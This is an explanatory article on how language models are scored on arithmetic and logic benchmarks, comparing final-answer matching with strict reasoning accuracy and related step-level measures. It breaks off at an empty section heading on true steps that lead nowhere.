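# Strict Reasoning Accuracy: Scoring Language Models on Every Step as Well as the Answer

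## How language models are tested on arithmetic and logic

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, a fragment of a word at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. If the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. To test how well these models reason, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with known answers. A model's score is the percentage of problems it gets right.

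Most benchmarks score only the final answer, even when a model writes half a page of working first. Strict reasoning accuracy gives a model credit for a problem only when every step of the working is correct. How much difference this makes depends on how the ordinary tests are designed and which errors they miss.

### Two problems and their written solutions

Ernesto is 11. In three years Jayden will be half as old as Ernesto. How old is Jayden now?

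This problem comes from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, and *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) reproduces it with its official solution. In three years Ernesto will be 11 + 3 = 14 and Jayden will be 14 / 2 = 7, so Jayden is now 7 − 3 = 4. The solution ends with a row of hash marks and the number 4, so that a grading program can find the answer.

A logic problem can be just as short. John picks up an apple, walks to the office, then to the kitchen, and drops the apple there. Where was the apple before the kitchen? The solver has to chain three facts without calculating anything: John has the apple from the start, his first stop is the office, and the kitchen comes next. The answer is the office. The problem comes from bAbI, a collection that Weston, Bordes and colleagues built to test one reasoning skill at a time and described in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*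 (2015).

In both cases the model produces a written solution, meaning the sequence of steps and the final answer that it shows the reader. (The survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, uses the name "reasoning trace" for the steps without the answer.)

Models write out steps partly because doing so improves their answers, though this wasn't clear at first. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to solve the problems with full working, and it got 20.6% right. When they trained it to give only the answer, it got 5.2%. But in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that their models did worse on competition problems when they wrote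 steps before answering. By 2025, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues were leaving models that weren't trained to reason before answering off the *MathArena* leaderboard, because those models consistently scored lower.

### The main test sets

GSM8K has about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. bAbI has twenty kinds of small puzzle, most of them about people carrying things between rooms. A simulated world generates the puzzles and their answers. MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Olympiad problems come from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and often require a full proof instead of a number. Synthetic logic problems are sets of facts and if-then rules in plain English, and a program usually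 generates them. ProofWriter, a well-known set of these problems, has a formal proof for each example.

The harder sets no longer challenge good models much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, while working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

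### Matching the answer to a key

In automatic grading, a program finds the final answer in the model's output, puts it into a standard form, and compares it with the answer key. Most published tables report final-answer accuracy, which is the share of problems where the model's answer matches the key.

GSM8K answers are easy to check automatically because they are whole numbers. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which a program takes the last number in the output and marks the problem solved if it exactly matches the answer key. The paper calls this criterion "intentionally strict", but it is strict only about the number. A solution with faulty steps passes if it ends in the right number, and a good solution can fail if another number follows the answer, as in "Jayden is 4 now and will be 7 in 3 years", where the last number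 is 3. Because of such cases, some evaluators extract the answer in two ways. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies both "strict" and "flexible" extraction to GSM8K. Both terms refer to how the program finds the answer, and neither method checks the steps.

Competition mathematics needs more care because an answer may be a fraction containing a square root, or a pair of coordinates. Hendrycks and colleagues handled this in MATH by controlling the format. Every answer appears inside a "boxed" command in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, so the program can find it. Probabilities must be simplified fractions, and polynomials must be written from the highest power down. The comparison then ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without its units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal.

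Rules like these never cover every case, and different teams write different ones. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that the choice of matching program alone can change a score on MATH by up to 5%. Balunovic and colleagues check answers more thoroughly than most teams. Their parser turns the answer into an algebraic expression and tests whether it is equivalent to the answer key, a language model also judges the answer, and a person reviews any case where the two disagree.

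Even with that extra work, matching takes very little effort, which is the main reason it became standard. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and labelled all 750,000 or so as correct or incorrect without anyone having to read the working. Matching is also fast enough to rerun whenever a new model appears, and the same output always gets the same mark, provided everyone uses the same matching program.

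Dataset designers have shaped their problems around these advantages. Weston and colleagues restricted bAbI answers to a single word or a list of words so that grading would be clear-cut. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted answers that were unique once formatted, so that they could grade without theorem-proving software or looser scores such as BLEU, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Proofs have no short answer to match, so for the twelve olympiad proof problems in *MathArena*, Balunovic and colleagues had to write marking schemes and have two human judges grade each solution.

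### Three ways to ask the same question

Most benchmarks use one of three formats. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) puts the same problems into all three. In the short-answer format, the Jayden problem appears unchanged, and the model has to produce the answer, 4, itself. In the multiple-choice format, the model has to pick from a list of options, say (a) 7, (b) 4, (c) 5, (d) 14 and (e) "Something else". In the true-or-false format, the problem ends with "Is the answer 4?", and the model only has to accept or reject that answer.

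Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are easier for a program to grade, because a single letter or the word "True" is simpler to find and compare than a formula. But a model is also more likely to get them right by guessing. A blind guess is right one time in five with five options, and one time in two on a true-or-false question.

Even without guessing blindly, a model can get the right answer after a miscalculation. Suppose a true-or-false question asks whether Jayden is 9, which is wrong, and the model miscalculates Jayden's age as 5. It will correctly answer "False". When a proposed answer is wrong, nearly any miscalculation leads to the correct verdict. Multiple-choice questions can also hide errors, because a model whose arithmetic is slightly off can still pick the option nearest its result.

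### Scores close to the ceiling

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from their results, that a model trained by their baseline method would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, tens of thousands of times as many as the largest model they tested. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested the three models of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family on GSM8K. The two larger ones, Sonnet and Opus, both scored 97.0%, and only 2.7% of the problems were solved by none of the three. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

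A model that scores 97% on GSM8K has less room to improve than it seems, because the answer key contains mistakes. *KisMATH* (2025) describes a check of 1,000 GSM8K test problems that examined cases where a strong model disagreed with the key. Eleven answers in the key were wrong, and nine questions were ambiguous. A flawless solver would therefore have scored between 98.0% and 98.9% on that sample, depending on how many of its answers to the ambiguous questions matched the key.

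Stanford HAI gives a much higher rate of invalid questions for GSM8K, 42%, but this figure may not apply to the whole test set. The chart behind it labels the quantity "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real hits among the 50 items that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If it means that here, 42% is 21 invalid questions. That would be 1.6% of the 1,319 questions in the test set, which fits the *KisMATH* count fairly well.

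Most of the remaining room for improvement is within sampling noise. The standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), or about half a percentage point for a score of 97% on 1,319 questions. Two models at that level have to differ by around 1.3 points for the difference to mean much (comparing them problem by problem can detect somewhat smaller differences), and the ceiling is only one to two points above 97%.

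This condition is usually called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when statistics can no longer reliably separate the top models and their scores are approaching the highest level observed. They found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) uses a simpler cut-off of 90%, which the best scores on GSM8K have passed.

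Language models still make errors on school arithmetic. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) argues that researchers tend to blame the last few failures on wrong answer keys and move on to a harder test, even though some of those failures are real. These results also cover only final answers, and a model can reach the top score on those while still writing steps that a careful reader would reject.

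### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong steps

Here is another solution to the Jayden problem, invented for illustration:

> In 3 years Ernesto will be 11 − 3 = 8. Half of 8 is 4. So Jayden is 4 years old now.

The answer matches the key, but the reasoning contains two errors. It subtracts 3 from Ernesto's age when it should add 3, because Ernesto gets older. It also leaves out the last step, since half of Ernesto's future age is Jayden's future age, and 3 must still be subtracted to get Jayden's present age. The errors cancel because the wrong subtraction makes the halved figure 3 too small (4 instead of 7), and the missing step would have subtracted exactly 3.

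They would cancel for any other ages too, since (*E* + 3)/2 − 3 equals (*E* − 3)/2 for any value of Ernesto's age *E*. Testing the model again with new numbers would not expose the mistake, so someone has to read the sentences to find it.

With two things to get right, the answer and the steps, a written solution can turn out in four ways.

| Final answer | Steps | Example | Result of answer matching |
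|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All right | 11 + 3 = 14; 14 / 2 = 7; 7 − 3 = 4. Answer: 4 | Correct |
| Right | At least one wrong | "Ernesto will be 11 − 3 = 8", half of 8 is 4. Answer: 4 | Correct |
| Wrong | All right | 11 + 3 = 14; 14 / 2 = 7; 7 − 3 = 4. Chosen option: (a) 7 | Incorrect |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 11 + 3 = 14; 14 / 2 = 8; 8 − 3 = 5. Answer: 5 | Incorrect |

A right answer with a wrong step is a false positive. Errors that cancel out are one source of false positives, but probably not the most common. Song and colleagues describe models that first commit to a correct option or verdict and then write down faulty reasoning.

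Models also give wrong answers after correct steps, mostly when they have to convert a result into a letter or a verdict. Song and colleagues saw models calculate correctly and then choose the wrong option, or finish the reasoning without choosing one. A correct answer can also be marked wrong because of a mistake in the answer key. The *KisMATH* sample had eleven problems with wrong keys, and a model that did everything right would have lost the point on each.

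Cobbe and colleagues used their 750,000 labels to train a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. They recognized from the start that some solutions labeled "correct" were false positives, which reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Answer matching cannot filter these out because it gives the top two rows of the table the same mark. A final-answer accuracy of 97% is the sum of those two rows and does not show how much comes from each.

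## The strict rule and the scores it is confused with

To find out how much of a 97% score comes from solutions with sound reasoning, graders need a rule for when the steps of a solution count as right. Under the strict rule, a solution fails if any step is wrong. Published papers also report several other measures of step correctness, often under similar names, and the same set of solutions can score 60% on one measure and 95% on another.

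### One wrong step is enough

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, write the rule as a product. Take a solution with steps numbered 1 to *n*. The grader gives step *i* a value *v*ᵢ, which is 1 if the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and 0 if it doesn't. The score of the solution is

*R* = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ

so it is 1 if every step passes and 0 otherwise.

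The flawed solution to the Jayden problem has its two errors in the first and last steps, which both get 0. The step between them, "Half of 8 is 4", gets 1, at least from a grader who accepts the 8. The product is 0 × 1 × 0 = 0, although the answer is right. (Graders can disagree about what makes a step wrong. The formula only combines their verdicts.)

Reasoning accuracy is the average of *R* over all the problems in a test, which is the share of problems on which every written step is correct. Song and colleagues use this name and say that, to get credit for its reasoning, a model "needs to output all the reasoning steps correctly". Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) had already written in *RECEVAL* that "for a reasoning chain to be correct, every step must be correct".

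Prasad and colleagues also define a correct step. They divide each step into separate claims, one of which is the conclusion and the rest premises. The conclusion must follow from the premises in the same step, and it must not contradict the problem or any earlier conclusion. In one of their examples, a model's step has the premises that the moon is a kind of moon and the earth is a kind of planet, and the conclusion that both are planets, which does not follow. They treat informativeness as a separate property. A step that repeats a known fact is correct even though it brings the solution no closer to the answer, so the strict rule does not penalize it.

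Their automatic version replaces the ones and zeros with probabilities from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A chain of steps gets the score of its worst step. On chains where the researchers had planted made-up facts, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with the presence of the error, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier method. On real GSM8K solutions, its correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was only 0.36.

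If every step is scored 0 or 1, the minimum of the scores equals their product. The two can differ when the scores are probabilities. For example, ten steps at 0.95 each have a minimum of 0.95 and a product of 0.60. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. The paper uses the product of these scores and notes that this slightly penalizes longer solutions. Choosing between the product and the minimum made little difference to how well the model picked out good solutions.

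### Ten solutions, four scores

Suppose a model writes solutions to ten problems. Six have every step and the answer right. Two reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. One has every step right but selects the wrong option, and one has both a wrong step and a wrong answer.

| Measure | Solutions that count | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | 8 with the right answer | 10 | 80% |
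| Reasoning accuracy | 7 with every step right | 10 | 70% |
| Joint accuracy | 6 with the right answer and every step right | 10 | 60% |
| False-positive share | 2 with the right answer and a wrong step | 8 right answers | 25% |

The false-positive share has a different denominator from the rest because it ignores solutions with wrong answers. It connects final-answer accuracy to joint accuracy. Let *N* be the number of problems, *C* the number of right answers and *F* the number of false positives. Joint accuracy is (*C* − *F*)/*N*, which equals *C*/*N* × (*C* − *F*)/*C*. In words:

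joint accuracy = final-answer accuracy × (1 − false-positive share)

In the example, 80% × 75% = 60%. The second factor is never more than 1, so joint accuracy can't exceed final-answer accuracy.

Reasoning accuracy can be higher than answer accuracy because it also counts solutions with sound steps and a wrong answer. In one test by Song and colleagues, "Something else" was the correct option for every multiple-choice question. GPT-3.5 selected the right option on 16.67% of the GSM8K problems and reasoned correctly on 80.00%. So it reasoned correctly but selected the wrong option on at least 63% of the problems.

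Readers cannot calculate joint accuracy from a paper that reports only final-answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy. If those scores are 80% and 70%, joint accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of the solutions with correct reasoning also have correct answers.

### The same measure under other names

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report all three terms of the identity as automatic accuracy, false positive rate and manual accuracy. Their annotators could overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer, so their manual accuracy may be a little higher than a fully strict joint accuracy.

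*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) calls joint accuracy "derivation accuracy." Its version checks the operation the model applies at each step but not the intermediate results the model writes down, and it fails any output longer than the standard solution. Guo and colleagues define "reasoning correctness" by the steps alone, but their overall figure for it, 39.7%, equals the share of solutions with both a right answer and sound reasoning. Either no solution with a wrong answer had sound steps, or the count left such solutions out.

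*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) calls joint accuracy "Overall Acc". One model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) checks the answer, and four more check the steps for generalizing from a few examples, logical gaps, improper rounding and miscalculation. A solution has to pass all five. The separate results show why it helps to require a correct answer too. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the rounding and miscalculation judges on every problem but got only 5.5% of the answers right. A limit on output length probably cut many of its solutions short, and an unfinished solution has fewer steps that could contain errors. Taken literally, the strict rule would pass a solution with no steps, because a product of no factors is 1.

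The false-positive share is often called trace error, a term taken from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The paper's introduction loosely describes trace error as how often a model makes any mistake in its reasoning, but the formal definition covers only problems with a right final answer. Uesato and colleagues chose this denominator because anyone with an answer key can easily filter out the wrong answers, and they wanted to measure the errors that remain.

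Applying the identity to their results changes how two of their models compare. One, which they trained by rewarding right final answers, got 76.5% of GSM8K answers right. The other, which they trained to imitate worked solutions, got 77.7%. Trace error was 19.8% for the first and 11.4% for the second, so joint accuracy was about 61% and 69%. The gap between the models grows from about one point in answer accuracy to more than seven in joint accuracy. The trace errors are rough, though. The first could be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, or 31.7% if only one did.

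A model can have a low trace error and still often reason badly, because trace error leaves out solutions with wrong answers. *GRACE* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) reports both trace error and "prefix correctness", the share of steps at which everything so far is right, across all solutions. For ordinary generation on GSM8K, a model judge found errors in 7.0% of right-answer solutions, but prefix correctness was 46.5%. Most of the bad reasoning was presumably in solutions with wrong answers.

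The false-positive share also has to come from the same solutions as the accuracy it corrects. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a false-positive share of 8% on MATH for a model with 62 billion parameters. The model scored 84.5% when it had 256 attempts at each problem and needed only one right answer. Applying the 8% share to that score would lower it to 78%. But the researchers inspected problems where majority voting had failed and a single attempt had reached the right answer, and they estimated that 30% of those answers were false positives. After correcting for this, they estimated only that the true score is above 68%.

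### Partial credit and the first error

Average step accuracy gives partial credit. *Multi-Physics* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Chinese high-school physics problems, uses a model judge to decide which steps are correct. It calculates the fraction of correct steps for each question, then averages these fractions over all questions, so a question with three steps counts as much as one with ten.

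Suppose each of the ten solutions above has ten steps, and the three flawed ones contain five wrong steps in total. Average step accuracy is then 95%, while reasoning accuracy is 70% and joint accuracy is 60%.

Partial credit can also rank a solution with a wrong answer above one with a right answer. *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a set of generated problems that mix logic and arithmetic, contains an example. In one solution, the model miscalculated 25913 as 26047, but the next operation took the smaller of −69 and a large positive number computed from that result. The answer, −69, was still correct, and the solution scored 0.6 for its steps. In another, the model made its only error in the last calculation and got the wrong answer, but scored 5/6, whereas the strict rule gives both solutions 0.

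Some graders only look for the first error. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing graders, requires the grader to return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. This result also gives the strict score, since a solution passes only if the grader returns −1. Stopping at the first error avoids the debatable question of whether a later step is correct if it follows logically from a false premise.

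Partial credit requires deciding whether a step that follows from an earlier mistake counts as wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of human-graded solutions to olympiad problems, counts every such step as wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as correct if it properly updates the previous result, even when that result was wrong. If a ten-step solution has one slip, in step 2, and every later step depends on it, its step accuracy is 10% under the first convention and 90% under the second. Its strict score is 0 under both, because a single error is enough to make it 0.

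### The effect of length

If each step is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, a solution with *n* steps has no errors with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, that probability is 90% for ten steps and 61% for fifty, and it falls below half at 69 steps.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves a version of this law and adds an upper bound, *e*^(−*εn*), where *ε* is the chance of an error at each step. The proof assumes that the final answer is right exactly when all the steps are. Under this assumption, there are no false positives or wrong selections, so final-answer, reasoning and joint accuracy are equal.

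Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate drops to *s*, which is roughly ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a success rate of one half, this gives 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 138 at 99.5%. This half-point gain barely changes average step accuracy, but it doubles the number of steps the model can complete without an error half the time.

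Length also complicates comparisons between models. On the questions in *Multi-Physics* with their images, Gemma-3-27B wrote 7.5 steps on average and Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote 3.2. If both were right on 95% of steps, independently, solutions of those lengths would be free of errors about 68% and 85% of the time. The model that wrote less would have the higher strict score without being any more reliable per step. (In practice a longer step probably contains more that can go wrong, which would narrow the gap.)

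### Errors that come in clusters

Independence is a strong assumption. In the earlier example of ten solutions with ten steps each, five of the hundred steps are wrong, so average step accuracy is 95% and the independence formula predicts a strict score of 60%. The actual strict score is 50% if the errors fall in five different solutions and 90% if they all fall in one.

The range is just as wide for real results. Luo and colleagues report an average step accuracy of 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 5.0 steps per solution. If every solution had exactly five steps, the model's reasoning accuracy could be anywhere from 25% to 85%.

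*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) provides direct evidence that errors cluster in long chains of reasoning. It reports an error rate of 3.1% for steps that follow a correct step and 8.9% for steps that follow an error. The higher rate after an error doesn't affect the strict score, which depends on the chance of an error-free solution. That chance is the product of each step's chance of being right given that all earlier steps were right.

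With an error rate of 3.1% at each of these steps, a ten-step solution would be free of errors 73% of the time. The overall error rate would settle at about 3.3% if each step depended only on the one before it. Someone who knew only that overall rate and assumed the steps were independent would predict 72%. For fifty steps, the two figures are 21% and 19%. They are close because errors are rare enough here that few steps come after one.

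Sinha and colleagues separated two reasons why models become less reliable as a task goes on. They gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in, which requires no planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model in this first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier outputs with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. More errors led to lower accuracy at turn 100, except in models trained to reason before answering. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level.

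A solution fails the strict rule at its first mistake, so any further mistakes which that one causes lower average step accuracy but not the strict score. However, *p* also falls as a solution gets longer, even when every earlier step is correct, and this decline lowers the strict score. A value of *p* measured on short problems therefore gives too optimistic a forecast for long ones.

Reliability may vary along a solution in other ways. Pandit and colleagues found that models tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which models carry out tasks through a series of actions. The fault that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. Early decisions may be riskier in such tasks, or the runs may have contained several faults, the first of which would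 tend to come early anyway.

Differences between problems can instead raise the strict score above the formula's prediction. Suppose a model is right on every step in the easy half of a test and on 98% of steps in the hard half. Its average is 99%, so the formula predicts that 61% of fifty-step solutions will be free of errors. The true figure is 68%, because all the errors fall in the hard half.

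The solutions in *Hard2Verify* depart much further from the formula. They average about nine steps, and 58% of all steps are correct. If steps were independent, nine in a row would all be correct 0.7% of the time. The formula predicts an even lower score for Claude Sonnet 4, which had the lowest step accuracy of the three models tested and wrote the most steps, but 4 of its 72 solutions (5.6%) were entirely correct. Much of this clustering of errors comes from the grading convention, which marks a step wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. It is therefore worth checking how graders treated steps after a mistake before putting a published step accuracy into *pⁿ*.

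### Steps solved alone

Another way to predict whole solutions would be to test each step as a separate problem, and *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this. A strong model wrote intermediate goals, or milestones, for each of 354 mathematics problems. Six other models attempted the milestones one at a time, and also the full problem, with and without the milestones and their answers. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, a model could solve every milestone separately but never the full problem, even when given all the milestone answers. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%.

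This is good evidence that a model may be unable to solve a problem even when it can solve the parts, but it is only indirect evidence about *pⁿ*. A model passed a milestone if it got the answer right in at least one of eight attempts, so a model with a 30% chance per attempt would pass 94% of the time. The tests left out the last step, combining the results, and some milestone lists also omitted a necessary intermediate step. The researchers also chose problems that a smaller model had failed to solve even though it solved the parts. They graded only answers, so the results don't show how often the steps a model writes within a full solution are wrong.

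## What counts as a step and what counts as an error

To check every step of a solution, a grader needs rules for where each step begins and ends and which faults make it wrong. Research teams use different rules, so "every step is correct" has no single meaning, and the same solution can pass under one team's rules and fail under another's.

A very small problem is enough to show the differences. A shop has 48 apples, sells half of them and then receives 10 more. How many apples does it have now? Suppose a model writes this:

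> (1) 48 / 2 = 26. Wait, 48 / 2 = 24, so 24 apples remain.
>
> (2) An apple weighs about 5 kilograms.
>
> (3) 24 + 10 = 34. The shop now has 34 apples.

The answer is right, but the solution contains a miscalculation, which the model immediately corrects, and a false remark unrelated to the question.

### Dividing the solution

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is by sentence, as *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) did when testing models on altered versions of well-known logic puzzles. Another common method is to split the text at blank lines. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) points out that this fails on text without blank lines, such as some computer code, and has a language model insert markers between steps instead. Guo and colleagues also divide solutions automatically, but they join any piece shorter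 than 12 tokens (words or fragments of words) to the next piece so that each step has enough content to judge.

A second approach is to make the model number its own steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions. They prompted for numbered steps with one logical operation in each, and the graders used the numbering unchanged. Nobody has to divide the solution into steps afterwards, but how much goes into each step depends on the model. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that the layout of a solution depends heavily on the examples a model learned from, so steps can differ in size between models.

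The third unit is the inference, meaning a conclusion together with the premises that support it. Prasad and colleagues define a correct step in terms of premises and conclusions, and they found these units with software that labels the role of each phrase in a sentence. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had annotators take one sentence at a time and separate its premise from its conclusion. Between 17% and 19% of the sentences had no conclusion to check, because they only repeated a clue or an earlier finding.

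The apple solution has five sentences, three numbered steps and three inferences (from 48 to 26, from 48 to 24, and from 24 and 10 to 34). Average step accuracy is 60% if each sentence counts as a step, because two of the five are false. It is 67% if each inference counts as a step, because one of the three is wrong and the remark about weight is not an inference. If the numbered steps are used, it is 33% if the corrected slip makes step 1 wrong and 67% if it doesn't.

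The strict score depends less on how the solution is divided into steps. If a grader counts every false statement as an error, the solution scores 0 however it is divided, because joining two sentences doesn't remove the error. The division matters when the grader is more lenient. A grader who judges each numbered step by its result could pass step 1, which ends with the correct 24, but one who grades by sentence has to judge "48 / 2 = 26" alone. The 12-token rule of Guo and colleagues would merge the slip with its correction even if they had started as separate steps.

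Dividing a solution into more steps also gives a fallible grader more chances to fail a correct one. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. A flawless solution then passes 90% of the time if it has 5 steps and 36% of the time if it has 51. Solutions can differ this much in length. Among the puzzle solutions with wrong answers that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined, Llama's averaged 5.0 sentences and Qwen's averaged 51.1.

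### Four qualities of a step

Once the steps are settled, a grader needs to know what to look for in them. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in published work into four groups:

- *Groundedness*, which many papers call factuality, means that a step agrees with the problem and any documents supplied with it. The survey avoids the commoner word because its usual definition leaves out faithfulness to the question itself, such as using the numbers it gives.
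- *Validity* means that a step contains no error of logic or calculation, given what came before.
- *Coherence* means that the earlier steps have supplied what this one needs.
- *Utility* means that a step helps to reach the right answer.

The survey distinguishes ungrounded steps from invalid ones using the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the problem gives the year as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, because those numbers add up to 1955.

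In the apple problem, "The shop has 84 apples" would be ungrounded, and "48 / 2 = 26" is invalid. "Now add 10 to 24" would be incoherent if nothing had explained the 24. The remark about weight would have no utility even if it were true.

A strict rule can require any combination of these qualities. If it requires only groundedness and validity, a solution fails if it contains a false statement. If the rule also requires coherence, a solution with gaps fails too, and if it adds utility, so does one with detours. All the conventions compared here require validity in some form. They differ mostly on the other three qualities and on how much a harmless error counts.

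### Errors that leave the answer intact

Yeadon and colleagues have the strictest rule on false statements. They record the first step where the model commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or its own earlier reasoning. The claim counts as an error even if the model later corrects it or nothing depends on it. They choose the first false step rather than the one most responsible for the answer because deciding what caused a wrong answer requires a second, less reliable judgement.

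The rule still allows exploration. A model may try conservation of energy, apply it correctly, find that it doesn't help and move on. Misapplying the principle is an error, even if the model then abandons the approach. A false statement counts as an error only if the model commits to it. For example, a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational often begins by supposing that it is rational, which is not an error because the model isn't asserting it.

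How much this convention matters can be seen in the 24 solutions that had a right answer and at least one error. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the errors by the part they played:

| Role of the error | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired later, or made while exploring | 8 | The model wrote that a quantity was 1, then calculated several steps later that it was *d* |
| In a side remark | 7 | The model misdescribed the phase of a wave when the question asked only for its amplitude |
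| In the main calculation, without changing the result | 7 | The same wrong factor appeared in two places and cancelled out |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 | The model argued correctly for "down", but about the wrong quantity |

Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 16% are false positives if all 24 count. That share drops to 6% if the grader excuses repaired errors and side remarks, and to 1% if the grader also excuses errors that didn't change the result.

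Wang and colleagues were more lenient. Their annotators looked for jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors, but let minor errors pass if the answer was unaffected, so that they could focus on substantial flaws. This exception is hard to apply because the solutions all had right answers, so no error had prevented the right answer. The annotators also counted some miscalculations whose effects other errors might offset. In one example, which counts as a false positive, a model gives the sum of the cube root of 4, the cube root of 2 and 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847. An annotator therefore has to judge how much the argument depends on the faulty step, which is the kind of judgement Yeadon and colleagues wanted to avoid.

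The treatment of corrected errors matters more now that models reason at length. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that the reasoning of such models includes hesitation, backtracking and changed conclusions, which existing scoring methods were not designed to handle. A wrong step gets a low score for both validity and utility even if a sound correction follows. Under the strict rule, a model that corrects its mistakes within the written solution can therefore score lower than one that corrects them before writing it.

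None of the four step judges in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* checks for false side remarks. The judge for generalizing from examples allows a model to substitute convenient numbers to explore an inequality or to show that a claim fails, but not to conclude that the inequality holds everywhere because it held for those numbers. Guo and colleagues use five error types. The first, "solution by guess", covers much the same fault, and the other four are circular reasoning, mistakes in manipulating inequalities, calculation errors and logical fallacies.

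### Gaps and steps out of order

An omission is harder to grade than a false statement because the grader has to notice what is missing and decide whether it should have been included. Yeadon and colleagues don't count a missing derivation or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error, although they do count a false claim that follows the gap. Wang and colleagues penalize omissions, and one of their false positives is a competition solution that gives the answer without any intermediate calculation.

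*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* sets an intermediate standard. Its judge for logical gaps accepts simple algebra and well-known theorems without proof, but fails a solution for an important claim with no visible support, such as "a numerical check confirms" without any numbers. This judge failed more solutions than any of the other three. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues were stricter, telling uncertain annotators to mark an error if the reasoning seemed insufficiently justified. An unsupported but plausible claim would therefore probably fail under their guidelines but pass under those of Yeadon and colleagues.

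Guo and colleagues define correct reasoning as requiring each step to follow from what came before, and they also rule out logical gaps and unjustified conclusions. The first condition alone doesn't exclude gaps. In the apple problem, "The shop now has 34 apples" follows logically from the problem, so a solution consisting of that one sentence would satisfy the condition. The same is true of any mathematics problem whose answer follows from its statement. To exclude gaps, a rule also has to limit how far a single step may go, and the right limit depends on the reader. For example, a child learning division may need to see the step 48 / 2 = 24, which an accountant wouldn't need.

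Lee and Hockenmaier's terms imply that if a step is removed, the next one is still valid but becomes incoherent. They find no agreement on which steps a solution may omit. In one collection of science explanations, two groups of annotators disagreed on whether a fact as obvious as "A part of something is present in that something" was necessary.

Steps in the wrong order raise the same issue. If the apple solution put 24 + 10 = 34 before 48 / 2 = 24, both equations would still be true and follow from the problem. The solution would be valid but incoherent. Few conventions deal with this case directly. Under the rules Yeadon and colleagues use, the solution would pass because it contains no false claim. Yeadon and colleagues asked annotators to rate coherence in a pilot study, but dropped the question because 92% of the ratings had the same value.

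### True steps that lead nowhere

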